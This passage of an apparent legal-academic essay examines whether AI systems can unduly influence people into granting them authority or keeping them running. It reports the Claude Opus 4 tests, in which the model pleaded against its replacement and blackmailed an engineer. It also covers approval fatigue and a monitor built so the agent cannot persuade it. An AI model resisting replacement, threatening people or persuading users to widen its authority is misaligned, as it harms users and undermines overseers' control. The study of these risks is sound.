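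Those conversations cannot show how far an AI system changes people's minds, because users were not randomly assigned to Claude. *AI out-persuades expert humans in text-based dialogue* (Hackenburg, Wagner and colleagues, 2026) reports four randomized experiments with 6,923 people and 18,978 text conversations. In the first three, participants rated their agreement with a British policy proposal from 0 to 100. They then talked for about 15 minutes with an AI system or a person trying to persuade them, and rated the proposal again. A comparison group chatted with an AI about something unrelated to politics. The researchers did not tell participants whether their partner was human.

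The human persuaders included 56 debaters, four of them world champions, who had all reached at least the semi-finals of a major international competition. They chose the policies, spent about eight paid hours researching them and competed for a top prize of £1,000. They moved opinions 8.3 points further than the neutral chat did, and the AI systems moved opinions 4.6 points further than the debaters did.

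Forty-three of the debaters returned for about eight hours of coaching. They could practise against the AI and see what it would have said at any point in their old conversations. Their score rose to 9.7 points, an improvement small enough to be due to chance, and they still trailed the AI by 4.1 points.

The AI lost its lead over the coached debaters only when the researchers limited it to roughly the debaters' speed and message length. Normally it replied in under a second with almost 300 words, while a debater took about 95 seconds to write 54. With these limits, it made about 12 checkable factual claims per conversation, down from 37. Across the human and AI groups, the number of claims closely predicted how much opinions changed.

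Inaccurate claims were about as strongly associated with persuasion as accurate ones, and participants were largely unable to tell them apart. This makes the influence hard to classify. Giving reasons is usually the least objectionable way to persuade someone, but a person who receives 37 claims in a quarter of an hour cannot check many of them. A court might see some resemblance to Odorizzi, in which two officials pressed a tired man in his apartment to decide at once, although these participants could end the conversation early and were not asked to sign anything.

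In the fourth experiment, 18 canvassers and Claude Opus 4.6 competed to persuade people to give some or all of a £1 bonus to Save the Children. The canvassers came from AppcoUK, a firm that had raised funds for the charity from 2016 to 2023. People who talked to a canvasser gave 6.6p more on average than people who had a neutral chat, while those who talked to the AI gave 21.3p more. The researchers therefore describe the AI as more than three times as effective. The AI clearly did better, but the exact ratio is uncertain because the canvassers' true effect could plausibly be anywhere from 1.5p to 11.6p.

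Most of the influence faded. In September 2026 the researchers contacted the participants again, a median of ten months after most of the policy conversations. Among those who answered, the AI's effect had fallen from 12.9 points to 1.9, and the human persuaders' effect was no longer detectable. People who had talked about Save the Children four and a half months earlier received a new £1 bonus, and neither the AI nor the canvassers had a detectable effect on how much of it they donated.

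A temporary persuasive effect can still matter if someone grants an AI system authority before the effect fades. If a user is persuaded to let an assistant pay bills without approval, the setting stays on after she stops finding the arguments convincing, until she reconsiders and turns it off.

The participants were paid survey-takers, and the human persuaders were strangers to them. Hackenburg and colleagues warn that the AI may not outperform persuaders whom people already know and trust. Persuaders of that kind are the usual defendants in undue influence cases. The AI systems were also told to persuade, so the experiments show what they can do under instruction but don't measure how often an ordinary assistant would try to persuade people.

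### Eight weeks of covert argument

In a longer experiment that came closer to ordinary use, Velez, Nikolovski and Kalla (2026, *Eight weeks of stealth AI persuasion has little effect on political views*) randomly divided 3,160 people into three groups. The first used a chatbot that covertly argued against their view on an economic policy whenever the subject came up naturally. The other two used an ordinary chatbot, and one of them then had a single openly persuasive conversation.

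Eight weeks of covert argument moved attitudes by 0.034 standard deviations, a unit based on how widely people's answers vary, while the single open conversation moved them by 0.36. On a question with two possible answers, these effects are equivalent to 1 and 21 percentage points. The 21 points are not comparable with the debaters' 8.3, which was measured on a scale of 0 to 100.

The experiment did not test whether trust built over eight weeks made the AI system more or less persuasive. Everyone used a chatbot for the eight weeks, including the people who then had the open conversation, and no group had that conversation without using a chatbot for eight weeks first.

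The two treatments also differed in how much argument people heard. The covert chatbot could argue only when the subject came up, and many people can go for weeks without discussing an economic policy with a chatbot, whereas the open conversation was entirely about the policy. The contrast is good evidence that slipping arguments into everyday use is a weak way to change political views, and it counts against the idea that covert influence is powerful simply because users do not notice it.

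Most people also don't leave questions of economic policy to their chatbot. The wife in Lord Hobhouse's example left only some decisions to her husband. Similarly, a user might ignore an assistant's political views but accept its advice about her inbox because she has watched it handle her inbox well.

Velez, Nikolovski and Kalla conclude that survey experiments probably overstate the danger to democracies, because a chatbot cannot force people into openly persuasive conversations. Tadepalli (2026) argues more broadly in *Where is all the AI persuasion?* that the persuasive power AI systems show in studies has not carried over to real life. Both arguments are fairly convincing for elections but weaker for an assistant that seeks more authority. Such an assistant has a natural reason to raise the subject whenever it needs permission to do something, and the person it asks has come to it for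 help with that task.

### Experts who followed a coin toss

In *Who's Aligned to Whom?*, Herdağdelen, Joren and Tamkin studied AI agents' influence over the decisions people make while working with them. They asked 50 specialists in causal inference to analyse data with an AI coding agent and recommend whether to continue a policy. The analysis involved four choices, each with two defensible answers. A coin toss decided which answer each specialist's agent would favour. The agent then made the best honest case for that answer, and the specialists did not know it had been assigned a preference.

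Participants chose the agent's preferred answer 86% of the time, compared with 50% expected by chance. Afterwards, more than half rated the final recommendation as more their own than the agent's. But when asked to justify their choices, 77% repeated the agent's talking points, sometimes almost word for word, and only 15% mentioned the agent in any answer.

Following the agent was not necessarily a mistake, because both answers were defensible and a busy expert lost little by accepting a reasonable suggestion. The sample of 50 people was also small. The participants' explanations are more troubling for a court. In Hammond, the trial judge gave weight to the fact that the gift was entirely Pritler's idea. A user may sincerely say that giving an assistant more authority was her own idea and still be repeating the assistant's reasons.

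### Approving what an agent asks to do

The best evidence about grants of authority comes from Claude Code, Anthropic's agent for programmers. In manual mode, it asks the user before running commands or changing files. According to Anthropic's *How we built Claude Code auto mode*, users accept 93% of these requests. Anthropic's *Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code* (2026) gives a later figure of 97%.

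Most of the commands are probably safe, so a high approval rate alone does not show carelessness. Users also reject 39% of the plans that Claude presents for approval, which suggests that they use their judgment when considering a whole proposal. Anthropic therefore tested how people respond to dangerous commands. A research vendor hired 1,053 professional testers for a coding study and replaced one permission request in each session with a clearly dangerous command. Only 143 testers, or 13.6%, refused it. Testers blocked about 17% of the dangerous commands that appeared early in a session, but only about 5% of those that appeared after 50 or more requests.

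The testers knew that someone was evaluating them, though not on what. They may also have been less careful than usual because they were working in a test environment, with none of their own code at risk. Still, the decline within a session supports Anthropic's explanation, which it calls approval fatigue. A user who clicks "approve" for the fiftieth time has formally consented, but that approval is weak evidence of what they wanted.

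Anthropic reports that 62% of users had either used a mode that skips permission checks or clicked "don't ask again" for shell commands, which can do almost anything on a computer. A quarter of interactive sessions began in that mode.

Experience changes how people supervise Claude Code. Anthropic studied this in early 2026, and The Greek Courier's *measuring ai agent autonomy in practice* (2026) reproduces part of its report. The longer people had held an account, the more often they let the agent run without any manual approval. Anthropic thought this suggested "a steady accumulation of trust", but noted that the default settings required approval for each action, so some users may have been adjusting the product to their preferences. People who never came to trust the agent may also have stopped using it. Digital Watch's *AI agent autonomy rises as users gain trust in Anthropic's Claude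 Code* reports that experienced users also interrupted the agent more often. They seem to have moved from approving each step to watching for trouble, rather than giving up supervision.

In August 2026 Anthropic made "auto mode" the default for new Claude Code sessions on several of its plans. In this mode an automated check, instead of the user, reviews the agent's actions and blocks those it classifies as risky. It blocked 89% of the dangerous commands from the test with 1,053 testers. Anthropic published the figures on human reviewers to support this change, so it had an interest in showing how often those reviewers fail. The change also lets an agent gain latitude without persuading anyone, because a user who does nothing gets the new default.

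The check reads only the user's messages and the actions Claude proposes. Anthropic removes Claude's own messages so that Claude cannot persuade the check to make a bad decision. A human user has no such protection, because the explanation of why a command is safe usually comes from the agent that proposed it.

### Measuring whether an assistant can enlarge its own authority

None of these studies measured whether an AI system can persuade people to give it more authority. Hackenburg and colleagues had their systems argue for policies and a charity, and the covert chatbot argued about economics. Anthropic counted cases in which users actually granted authority, but it did not randomize what Claude said beforehand.

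In one possible experiment, researchers would give people an assistant that handles their email and pays small bills from a budget the researchers provide. Users would have to approve every payment at first, but could turn on automatic payments in a menu at any time. For one group, the assistant would never mention the setting. Four other groups would receive a recommendation to turn it on, either from the assistant or in a notice from the researchers, and in either the first week or the ninth. The recommendation would have the same wording in all four groups, and every statement in it would be true.

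The notice helps to separate trust that the assistant has earned from the influence of its advice. If 20% of users turn on automatic payments after a notice in the first week, and 35% do after a notice in the ninth, the extra 15 points probably reflect two months of watching the assistant pay bills correctly. If the figures are 25% and 55% when the assistant makes the recommendation itself, its advantage over the notice has grown from 5 points to 20. The assistant's good record does not readily explain that growth.

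By a standard calculation, the researchers would need about 290 people in each group to have an 80% chance of detecting growth that large. Five groups would require about 1,450 people, less than half the number in the eight-week experiment on political views.

Researchers should mainly measure whether people change the setting, because asking how much they trust the assistant would not be enough. Experiments in *Artificial intelligence can persuade people to take political actions* (2026) compared effects on attitudes with effects on actions, and Hackenburg and colleagues cite them as evidence that the two can be unrelated. Researchers should also record whether users set a spending limit, and ask them to explain their choice to reveal any reasons they borrowed from the assistant.

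Another version could test disclosure by telling only some users that the assistant's maker earns more when people turn on automatic payments. In *Commercial Persuasion in AI-Mediated Conversations*, Salvi, Cuevas and Horta Ribeiro (2026) had 2,012 people choose a book with the help of a search engine or an AI agent, without telling them that a fifth of the products were sponsored.

Studies disagree about whether warning people that a chatbot intends to persuade them makes it less persuasive. *Toward Meaningful Transparency for AI Chatbots* (2026) reports that this disclosure reduced a chatbot's persuasiveness on British policy questions. In one version of the experiment, people saw the chatbot's exact instructions before the conversation. *Just the Facts* (2026) reports that a warning made no detectable difference in an experiment on belief in conspiracy theories, although the data could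 not rule out a reduction of up to about 6 points in the chatbot's effect of roughly 11 points. A warning may matter less when the chatbot is mostly presenting evidence.

These comparisons would measure influence, but they would not show that it was undue. To test that, the assistant could tell some users about a real drawback, such as a recent payment to the wrong account, and leave it out for others. After a month, an adviser with no stake in the product could review the record with every user who had turned on automatic payments, and each would choose again while the assistant was switched off. If users who had not been told about the mistaken payment were much more likely to change their minds than those who had, the omission probably contributed to their consent. If few people in either group changed their minds, the result would be harder to interpret, because after a month of not checking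 payments, some might no longer want to do the work themselves.

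## GPT-4o, Claude Opus 3 and other systems that people were moved to keep

A few real episodes come closer to that experiment than studies of political opinion do. In most of them, people had to decide whether a machine should keep running, and its words or manner may have affected their decision. Keeping a system running is different from giving it authority. A chatbot that a company puts back online can talk to people again, but it cannot spend their money or read their mail unless someone also lets it.

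### A robot that asked to stay on

The oldest episode took place in a German laboratory and is described in *Do a robot's social skills and its objection discourage interactants* (Horstmann, Bock and colleagues, 2018). Eighty-five people, nearly all students, each spent about ten minutes with Nao, a small humanoid robot. They planned a week of activities with it and answered questions such as whether they preferred pizza or pasta. The robot joked and talked about itself with some participants but kept to the task with the others. An experimenter in another room secretly chose its replies from a script.

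The experimenter then told each participant over a loudspeaker that they could switch the robot off if they liked. The robot begged 43 participants, chosen at random, not to switch it off and said it was scared that it would not "brighten up again". It stayed silent with the other 42. Thirteen of the 43 left it on, compared with one of the 42. Because participants were assigned at random, the objection itself must explain most of that difference.

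Fourteen people in all left the robot on. Eight said they had felt sorry for it, six said they had not wanted to act against its will, and three said the choice had been theirs.

The participants held the authority over the robot, and the most they granted it was a few more minutes switched on. They gave up nothing by leaving it on, yet 30 of the 43 who heard its objection still tried to switch it off. The researchers wrote the robot's lines, so it was not seeking anything for itself. Most of those who left it on did so out of concern for its welfare, and the robot's words produced that concern, so the concern is part of how the robot influenced them. The researchers had invented the robot's fear, and a person who invented the same fear to get a favour would naturally be accused of misrepresentation.

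The friendly conversation made no significant difference to whether people left the robot on. This is weak evidence against the idea that trust gives a machine influence, because ten minutes of small talk is not comparable to years of managing someone's farm. Horstmann and colleagues also cite an earlier experiment in which people hesitated three times longer to switch off a robot that had made agreeable or intelligent suggestions during a game.

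### Claude Opus 4's pleas

A language model can write its own objection to being replaced. Anthropic reported an example in May 2025 in the system card for Claude Opus 4, which describes its tests of the model. The testers had the model act as an assistant at a fictional company and gave it emails implying that a new AI system would soon replace it. They also instructed it to consider the long-term consequences of its actions for its goals. The model showed a strong preference for arguing for its continued existence by ethical means, such as "emailing pleas to key decisionmakers".

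Another result from these tests became better known, and the BBC reported it under the headline *AI system resorts to blackmail if told it will be removed*. The emails also implied that the engineer responsible for replacing the model was having an affair. When the testers left the model to choose between blackmail and accepting its replacement, it often threatened to reveal the affair. It did so in 84% of runs even when the emails said that the new system shared the model's values and was more capable.

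An English court would probably treat such a threat as duress if one person made it to another. A plea is much less objectionable. An employee about to lose her job may write to her manager, and if he changes his mind because she makes a good case, he has still decided freely. Lord Justice Ward drew a similar distinction when he said that a donor may be led but not driven.

The managers were fictional, so the tests cannot show whether the model's pleas would have persuaded people with real authority over its future. Anthropic reported how often the model attempted blackmail but not how often it pleaded. The instruction to think about goals may have encouraged both.

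Anthropic later cited Claude Opus 4's behaviour in these tests as one reason to change how it retires models. In *Commitments on model deprecation and preservation* (2025), it promised to preserve the weights (the numbers that make up a trained model) of every publicly released model for at least as long as the company exists. It also promised to interview models when it retires them and record their preferences, without promising to act on them. It argued that developers can reduce the risk of misconduct both by training models to respond better to retirement and by making retirement less worrying for them.

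The model's conduct therefore did change what its developer was prepared to give, but not through emotional appeal. Anthropic studied the behaviour, including threats, and adopted what it called a small and low-cost first step. Its other reasons were the needs of users and researchers and the possibility that models have welfare. This looks like ordinary risk management by a decision-maker that kept its independence. However, a concession made partly in response to blackmail in a test could look like a reward for it.

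### The campaign to bring back GPT-4o

OpenAI released GPT-4o in May 2024 and kept it as ChatGPT's default model for 451 days. On 7 August 2025 it launched GPT-5 and removed GPT-4o for most ChatGPT users. The programmer Simon Willison (2025) pointed out that these users got no transition period. Users protested, and on 8 August OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, wrote on Reddit that the company would restore the model for Plus subscribers and watch usage to decide how long to support it. Four days later OpenAI brought GPT-4o back by default for all paying users. According to VentureBeat's *OpenAI brings GPT-4o back as a default for all paying ChatGPT users*, Altman also promised "plenty of notice" if the company ever removed it again.

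On 29 January 2026 OpenAI (2026) announced in *Retiring GPT-4o and other ChatGPT models* that it would remove GPT-4o from ChatGPT on 13 February, giving users fifteen days' notice. It explained that only 0.1% of users still chose the model each day, but did not say whether this figure counted free users, who had not regained access to it. Business, enterprise and education customers could use GPT-4o in customised versions of ChatGPT until 3 April, OpenAI said. Fortune (2026) reported that some users were trying to keep using the model by setting up their own version through OpenAI's API, its interface for programmers.

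Two studies examined protesters' posts on X under the hashtag #keep4o. *Please, don't kill the only model that still feels human* (Lai, 2026) analysed 1,482 English posts from nine days in August 2025. About 27% expressed a personal bond with the model, and about 13% described depending on it for work or other practical tasks. Many users also resented losing the choice of model. One wrote, "I want to be able to pick who I talk to." Lai argues that this loss of choice helped turn private complaints into a collective protest, though the study found only an association. The posts came from just 381 accounts, and people writing for an audience may exaggerate their grief.

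*The User Side of AI Model Lifecycles* (Wu, 2026) covers the campaign until March 2026, using 61,846 posts from 6,270 accounts. A smaller OpenAI model, GPT-4o mini, sorted the posts into categories. Nearly 23,000 posts gave an explicit reason for keeping GPT-4o or opposing the changes to it, and each could count towards two categories. Trust, emotional support or a continuing relationship appeared in 37% of these posts, and the model's conversational style or the quality of its answers in 31%. Users' rights appeared in 29%, and the lack of an equivalent replacement in 28%.

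People could have had all of these reasons even if GPT-4o had never asked them for anything. Wu's scheme has no separate category for posts saying that the model wanted to continue or that its welfare mattered, so the study does not measure how common such posts were. GPT-4o did write its own eulogy during the GPT-5 launch demonstration, but at OpenAI's request.

*The Rise of Parasitic AI*, an essay from September 2025, attributes a larger role to the model. Its author searched Reddit by hand and found many users who posted manifestos or appeals for AI rights on behalf of a chatbot persona, which had usually first appeared in GPT-4o. The essay credits GPT-4o with having "inspired" the campaign for its return, and the author doubts this was just luck. One commenter suggested the users were acting out of misguided altruism, believing the personas were sentient beings in trouble.

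Both explanations could be true, since a persona's claim to be sentient may have aroused the altruism. The difference would matter to a court that followed Lord Justice Lindley in asking where an enthusiast's enthusiasm came from. But the essay relies on accounts that its author selected, and it does not trace the protest to anything GPT-4o told its users. It gives grounds for suspicion about some of those users but cannot explain the campaign as a whole.

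OpenAI made the decisions, and it had an ordinary commercial motive for the first one, because paying customers were complaining. It later explained that some subscribers had needed more time to move tasks such as creative work to a new model, and had preferred GPT-4o's "conversational style and warmth". In November, a member of its technical staff wrote of GPT-4o, "I hope it dies soon." If affection for the model had clouded the company's judgment, the second protest would probably have had some effect too. But OpenAI went ahead with the February retirement, even though Wu found that posting peaked around then.

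The users are more likely than the company to have been unduly influenced. Some had relied on GPT-4o for emotional support for months, and OpenAI's training had shaped the manner they became attached to. In April 2025, OpenAI withdrew an update that had made the model too flattering, saying it had "focused too much on short-term feedback" (quoted in Willison, 2025). When it later brought back GPT-4o, it did so only for paying users. But a company that wanted to exploit this attachment probably would not have removed the model without warning. Usefulness, habit, affection and annoyance at losing a choice are enough to explain most of the protest.

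### What Anthropic gave Claude Opus 3

In the first retirement interview, a pilot, Claude Sonnet 3.6 was broadly neutral about its own retirement. It made modest requests for Anthropic to standardise the interviews and give more support to users who valued a particular model. Anthropic then wrote a standard procedure and published a support page.

Claude Opus 3, which Anthropic released in March 2024, was the first model to go through the company's full retirement process. Anthropic retired it on 5 January 2026 but kept it available to paying users of its website and, on request, to programmers. It also gave the model a newsletter called Claude's Corner. *An update on our model deprecation commitments for Claude Opus 3* describes the continued access and the newsletter as early experiments.

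In its interview, Opus 3 wrote that it was "at peace with my own retirement", but that it hoped its "spark" would endure in some form. It also raised the question of how Anthropic could preserve models fairly and at scale. The published account includes no request from the model to stay online. Anthropic said it kept the model available mainly because of its unusual character, its interest to researchers and its popularity with users, some of them employees. The company said it could not afford to do this for every model and made no promise about future ones.

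The newsletter had more to do with the model's stated wishes. When Anthropic asked Opus 3 about its preferences, the model expressed interest in sharing its "musings, insights, or creative works" outside the usual questions and answers. Anthropic suggested a blog, and the model agreed. The company also calls this "Opus 3's request for an ongoing channel", which makes the model sound more assertive than the fuller account does. The initial plan was to publish weekly essays for at least three months. Anthropic reviews each essay and posts it by hand. It has said it will not edit the essays and will veto one only for a strong reason.

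This grant went beyond survival by giving the model a regular way to address the public. It was still small, because Anthropic could block any essay and the model could not publish anything by itself. Under Lindley's rule for small gifts, a challenger would need some proof of influence, and an answer to a direct question is weak proof.

Concern for the model's welfare is the obvious alternative explanation. Anthropic says it is uncertain whether its models have moral status and wants to act on their preferences, at least when doing so requires little sacrifice. But this explanation partly overlaps with influence, because much of the evidence about what Opus 3 preferred was text that Opus 3 had written, in a style that Anthropic's training had shaped and some of its staff already loved. Anthropic warns that context and a model's trust in the company can bias what the model says about its preferences.

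A sceptic could also attribute the decision to Anthropic's habits of thought. The Decoder's *Anthropic can't stop humanizing its AI models* takes that view in its title. Either way, the newsletter looks different from Dennis Pritler's uninformed gift in Hammond, because Anthropic knew what the newsletter involved and could end it.

### Sparing a system and trusting it

People can have quite different motives for keeping a system and for giving it more authority. A student may leave a robot on out of pity without thinking it is good at anything, but to let an assistant pay her bills, she has to believe it will pay them correctly. We can therefore infer little from the laboratory result about whether an assistant that sounds frightened could persuade her to give it access to her bank account.

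The protesters got GPT-4o back as a model they could talk to, but OpenAI did not let it handle every conversation. Wu reports that in September 2025 the head of ChatGPT confirmed that the service could switch to another model when a conversation became sensitive or emotional, whichever model the user had selected.

The law of undue influence would probably treat a decision to keep an AI system differently from a decision to give it more authority. If an old man keeps his housekeeper on for another year because he would miss her, ordinary affection explains his decision. Affection explains much less if he gives her control of his investments, and a court may ask what she told him. By analogy, a user's decision to keep a familiar chatbot rarely calls for explanation, even if the chatbot asked to stay.

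The distinction is less clear for an agent that already holds permissions. When a company shuts down an assistant that can read a user's mail and charge her card, the assistant loses those powers. If she persuades the company to postpone the shutdown, the assistant keeps them, although nobody has granted it anything new. Each extra month gives it more chances to advise her about what else it could do.

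None of these companies promised never to switch a system off. Such a promise would go further than the ones they made, because it would give up a power that people otherwise keep. Anthropic promised to preserve weights for a long time, but stored weights do nothing until someone runs them. Altman promised users notice, which limited OpenAI only slightly.

If an assistant pleads to stay on and its user feels sorry for it, she can leave it running but cancel its access to her payment card. That would fully grant the plea. If the assistant also argued for access to the card, it would be asking for authority, and her pity would no longer be a good reason to agree.

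## Proposals to apply undue influence to AI

Lawyers proposed applying the doctrine of undue influence to software several years before AI assistants became common. At first they focused mainly on algorithmic contracts, in which at least one party uses an algorithm to decide whether to make a contract or on what terms. Oxford Law Blogs (2018) made an early suggestion that the doctrine could limit the enforcement of such contracts against consumers. The worry was that powerful companies could otherwise discriminate perfectly between customers, for example by charging each one the most she would pay.

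In the Journal of Equity in 2020, Marco Rizzi and Natalie Skead considered contracts that an algorithm helps to form, rather than just carries out. People rely on algorithms because they seem trustworthy, and so may not reach an independent and fully informed decision. Rizzi and Skead noted that equity in Australia already deals with this problem through the doctrine of undue influence, and asked whether the doctrine could adapt and work alongside new regulation.

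Some scholars regard algorithms as mere tools that carry out the will of the people using them. Cheong and Zou report in *Resolving Wrongs in Algorithmic Contracting* (2025) that Rizzi and Skead think this view overlooks how actively machine-learning systems can set contract terms and how much control people give up to them. Rizzi and Skead must be right about this for undue influence to apply to algorithms, because a mere tool cannot influence anyone.

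But relying on an algorithm does not always create a confidential relationship. A shopper who trusts a price-comparison site expects its prices to be right, but she has not entrusted her financial affairs to it. She is like an ordinary bank customer, who in Lord Nicholls's view does not normally have a relationship of influence with the bank. Someone whose assistant has handled her bills and letters for a year has a stronger case that the relationship is confidential.

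### Experiments with manipulative screens

Dark patterns are user interfaces whose designers knowingly confuse or manipulate people, for example by making it much easier to accept all cookies than to refuse them. *Shining a Light on Dark Patterns* (Luguri and Strahilevitz, 2021) reports two large experiments with representative samples of American consumers. In the first, the researchers offered people a dubious service and randomly varied the screens they saw. People who saw mild dark patterns were more than twice as likely to sign up as a control group, and people who saw aggressive ones were almost four times as likely. Only the aggressive patterns provoked a strong backlash. Less educated people were more susceptible to the mild ones.

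In the second experiment, hidden information, trick questions and obstacles to refusing worked especially well, but messages urging people to act at once did not increase purchases. A court that applied Odorizzi's signs of excessive persuasion online might therefore look for the wrong things, because leaving out information may influence people there more than setting a deadline.

Luguri and Strahilevitz called undue influence "the most promising existing framework" in contract law for restricting dark patterns, because it covers unfair persuasion that impairs a person's judgment. However, courts usually require a special relationship, and a website's owner and its visitors are strangers. Luguri and Strahilevitz wrote that some courts define the relationship broadly, but conceded that their proposal would extend the doctrine.

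Hila Keren supported the proposal in a 2022 Jotwell review of their article, but noted that few cases use the broad definition. Keren developed a more general criticism in *The Unbearable Narrowness of Undue Influence* (2023). Courts look for a close relationship and an extremely vulnerable victim, and scholars have described typical claimants as people with a "morbid dependence" on someone else. This implies that ordinary people can resist manipulation without legal help. Keren answers that everyone depends on others, and cites research in which digital manipulation tricked even Google software engineers. Keren would use the doctrine against every form of contractual manipulation.

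The complaint about "morbid dependence" is valid, and English courts have partly addressed it. In Goldsworthy, the farmer did not have to show that his manager dominated him. But the wider proposal would remove a useful test. If ordinary human weakness were enough, judges could no longer use the presence of trust to distinguish a manipulated customer from one who just saw a good advertisement. Tjong Tjin Tai (2023), in *Contract Law and Persuasive Design*, observes that lawyers have hardly any theory of why some commercial influences are allowed, and suggests that influences built into a product's structure may need stronger regulation than traditional sales techniques.

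The doctrine of undue influence would need less extension to cover AI assistants than to cover cookie banners. People tell an assistant about their health, debts and marriages, and some let it run part of their lives. In some of these cases, a court could find the relationship of trust that the doctrine requires.

### Manipulation without a lie

Suppose an assistant knows from a man's letters that he feels guilty about neglecting his mother. It recommends a paid scheduling service and mentions, perhaps truthfully, that the service would give him more time to visit her.

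Faraoni (2024), in *A Contract Law Perspective on Manipulative Persuasive Technology*, argues that English and Italian contract law cannot deal adequately with computational manipulation, Faraoni's term for this kind of influence. An AI system collects data about a person, finds connections that humans would miss and uses them to affect his decision without his awareness. Faraoni thinks existing doctrines fail when the system does this without deceiving him, because they treat a person's motive for making a contract as irrelevant. Faraoni proposes making the motive relevant where AI manipulation was involved and treating the contract as "para-void", a new category between void and voidable.

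*AI-Enabled Manipulative Techniques* (Faraoni, 2026) considers contracts signed in England and Wales, where the European Union's ban on manipulative AI does not apply. Even where a ban exists, some people will be manipulated into signing contracts in breach of it, and someone will have to decide whether those contracts are valid. Faraoni's book *Contract Law and Computational Manipulation*, which Routledge accepted in November 2025, proposes legislation as well as a change in doctrine.

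The gap seems smaller for undue influence than for the rest of contract law. Lord Eldon was concerned with how an intention came about, and Lindley compared a gift with the motives that ordinarily lead people to make one. If the man with the neglected mother had long trusted the assistant with his affairs, he might already have a claim. Faraoni's proposal would matter more to people who have no such relationship with the software and may not know it is there. They would also be the least likely to sue, since they may never find out what influenced them.

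### Companies that invite trust

In *The undue influence of AI assistants, agents and companions*, Paterson and Bant (2026) examine AI systems that people now use. They accept that these systems can improve decisions by combining expertise with insights from a user's data, but are concerned that the systems may also unduly influence the user's choices. They note that the doctrine of undue influence generally applies between humans, whereas an AI system is not sentient and pursues purposes that humans have defined.

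Other scholars focus on those humans. Ayres and Balkin (2024), in *The Law of AI is the Law of Risky Agents Without Intentions*, compare AI programs to agents that create risks but intend nothing. They argue that the people and companies that use the programs are "the real parties in interest" and should bear the responsibility. Where a legal rule depends on intention, a court could presume that a program intends the reasonable and foreseeable consequences of its actions, or it could ignore intention and hold the company to an objective standard, such as reasonable care. A company that uses AI to do a fiduciary's work would have to meet the highest standard of care, because nobody should be able to reduce their duties by replacing a human agent with software.

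Ayres and Balkin apply this approach to defamation and copyright but do not work out when a company becomes a fiduciary. William Marks takes up that question in *AI Fiduciaries and the Law* (2026). More than a decade earlier, Balkin and Jonathan Zittrain had proposed treating digital platforms as "information fiduciaries", but the idea never took hold in law. Marks thinks it failed because platforms have no defined purpose and their users neither delegate much to them nor become vulnerable by trusting them. Companies now market AI systems as advisers, therapists and companions, which encourages users to delegate to them and trust them.

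Marks would have courts decide whether a deployer owes fiduciary duties by examining how it markets and designs the system, how the system presents itself in conversation, and how users rely on it. A system's own speech can therefore create the duty. If a general-purpose chatbot tells a widow she can leave her finances to it, then on Marks's account the company may have to act loyally towards her within the scope of what the chatbot undertook, even though nobody at the company wrote that sentence. The company would then be barred from taking kickbacks for steering her money or exploiting her emotional reliance on the chatbot. It would also owe her competence and confidentiality, and could not escape these duties through standard terms of service.

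Marks is more cautious about users who see an authority in a system that never claimed to be one, such as the people in Sharma and colleagues' study who called Claude "Master". Marks places them at the far end of a spectrum that runs from systems sold as advisers to systems that users project a role onto. The doctrine of undue influence might protect some of these users better, because a confidential relationship depends heavily on how much the grantor actually relied on the other party.

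*Designing Loyalty* (Genasci Smith, Wu and King, 2026) proposes a duty of loyalty for developers as well as deployers, especially in areas such as health and finance. Its example is Amazon's shopping agent, which can buy goods from competing websites without the customer leaving Amazon's app. Amazon does not tell customers how the agent weighs Amazon's own products against others. Genasci Smith and colleagues doubt that disclosing such conflicts of interest would be enough, because users may never see the options that an agent rejected.

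A duty of loyalty would apply from the time the user began to rely on the system, whereas undue influence lets her undo a grant of authority afterwards. If a court had already found that the deployer owed her loyalty, she could much more easily show that she trusted it, which could help her prove undue influence.

### Existing court decisions

No widely known court decision has applied undue influence to an AI system's influence over its user, though one may exist among the many unpublished lower-court rulings. Browning (2026) describes wrongful death lawsuits pending in several American states against companies that offer AI companions. The suits followed the suicides of teenage users, allegedly at their companions' urging. The families are not asking a court to undo a grant, so a win would show only that a company can be liable for what its chatbot told someone.

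A contract case from Singapore comes closer to the legal problem, although nobody in it claimed undue influence. In Quoine v B2C2 (2020), B2C2's trading program sold cryptocurrency at about 250 times the market price in 13 trades because of a fault in Quoine's platform. Quoine reversed the trades, and B2C2 sued. Quoine argued that the buyers had made a mistake that B2C2 could not fairly exploit. This raised the question of what B2C2 knew, given that its program had made the trades automatically.

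According to Cheong and Zou, most of the judges looked at the programmer's state of mind from the time of programming until the contracts were made. They found no evidence that the programmer knew, or should have known, that the buyers were mistaken, so Quoine lost. Their reasoning applied to a deterministic program, which does exactly what its instructions require. Jonathan Mance, who dissented, preferred to ask what an honest and reasonable trader would have understood in the circumstances.

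### A system without interests or a conscience

Judges in undue influence cases often use language about human character. Lord Nicholls wrote of someone who "preferred his own interests", and Bowen of a restriction on the recipient's conscience. A sceptic can reasonably object that an AI assistant has neither interests nor a conscience.

The company behind an AI system has interests, even if the system does not. Companies have no feelings, but courts often have to decide what a company knew or intended. Bant, in *Catching the Corporate Conscience*, proposes that courts find a company's state of mind in its systems, policies and practices. Suppose a deployer trains its assistant on user ratings, tracks how often users accept the assistant's requests for broader permissions, and pays bonuses when that number rises. A judge could conclude that the company was pursuing broader permissions even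 if every employee sincerely denied wanting to mislead anyone.

Gervais and Nay (2026), in *The Phantom Agent*, suggest another way to hold the company responsible. They would attribute an AI system's conduct to human principals through existing rules, such as those that make employers liable for employees. They also propose factors for courts to use in deciding when to treat the system's conduct as intentional for a particular legal purpose. Paterson and Bant, in earlier work that Cheong and Zou discuss, warned against describing algorithms as agents, because a business might then deny responsibility for results it did not expect. Gervais and Nay avoid much of that danger by requiring an identifiable human principal to answer for the system.

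Attribution is harder when nobody foresaw what the system would do. The majority in Quoine looked to the programmer's state of mind. That approach would work badly for a language model, because no programmer chose its words and there may be no relevant state of mind to find. Mance's reasonable trader test is a better guide. A court could consider what an honest human adviser would have realised if he had known what was in the assistant's records, such as last month's payment to the wrong account.

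The objection also matters less in cases of presumed undue influence, where the grantor does not have to prove actual wrongdoing. It matters least under the impaired-consent theory, which is based on the user's dependence rather than anyone's conscience.

The objection still has some force, because Lord Nicholls also said that undue influence implies impropriety, and a careful company may have had no way to foresee that its assistant would flatter a lonely user into giving it the password to her savings account. Ayres and Balkin's presumption would not help her, because it covers only foreseeable consequences. She would have to rely on the presumption of undue influence, and a judge might hesitate to apply it against a company that had done everything reasonable. Hammond suggests that the company's good conduct should not stop the judge, since the court in that case set aside the gift to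 Susan Osborn even though she had behaved well.

### Who receives the authority

An AI system cannot own a house or hold a bank account. If it persuades someone to give it authority, it is not obvious whom that person could sue or who would have to give anything back, and the answer depends on the authority they granted.

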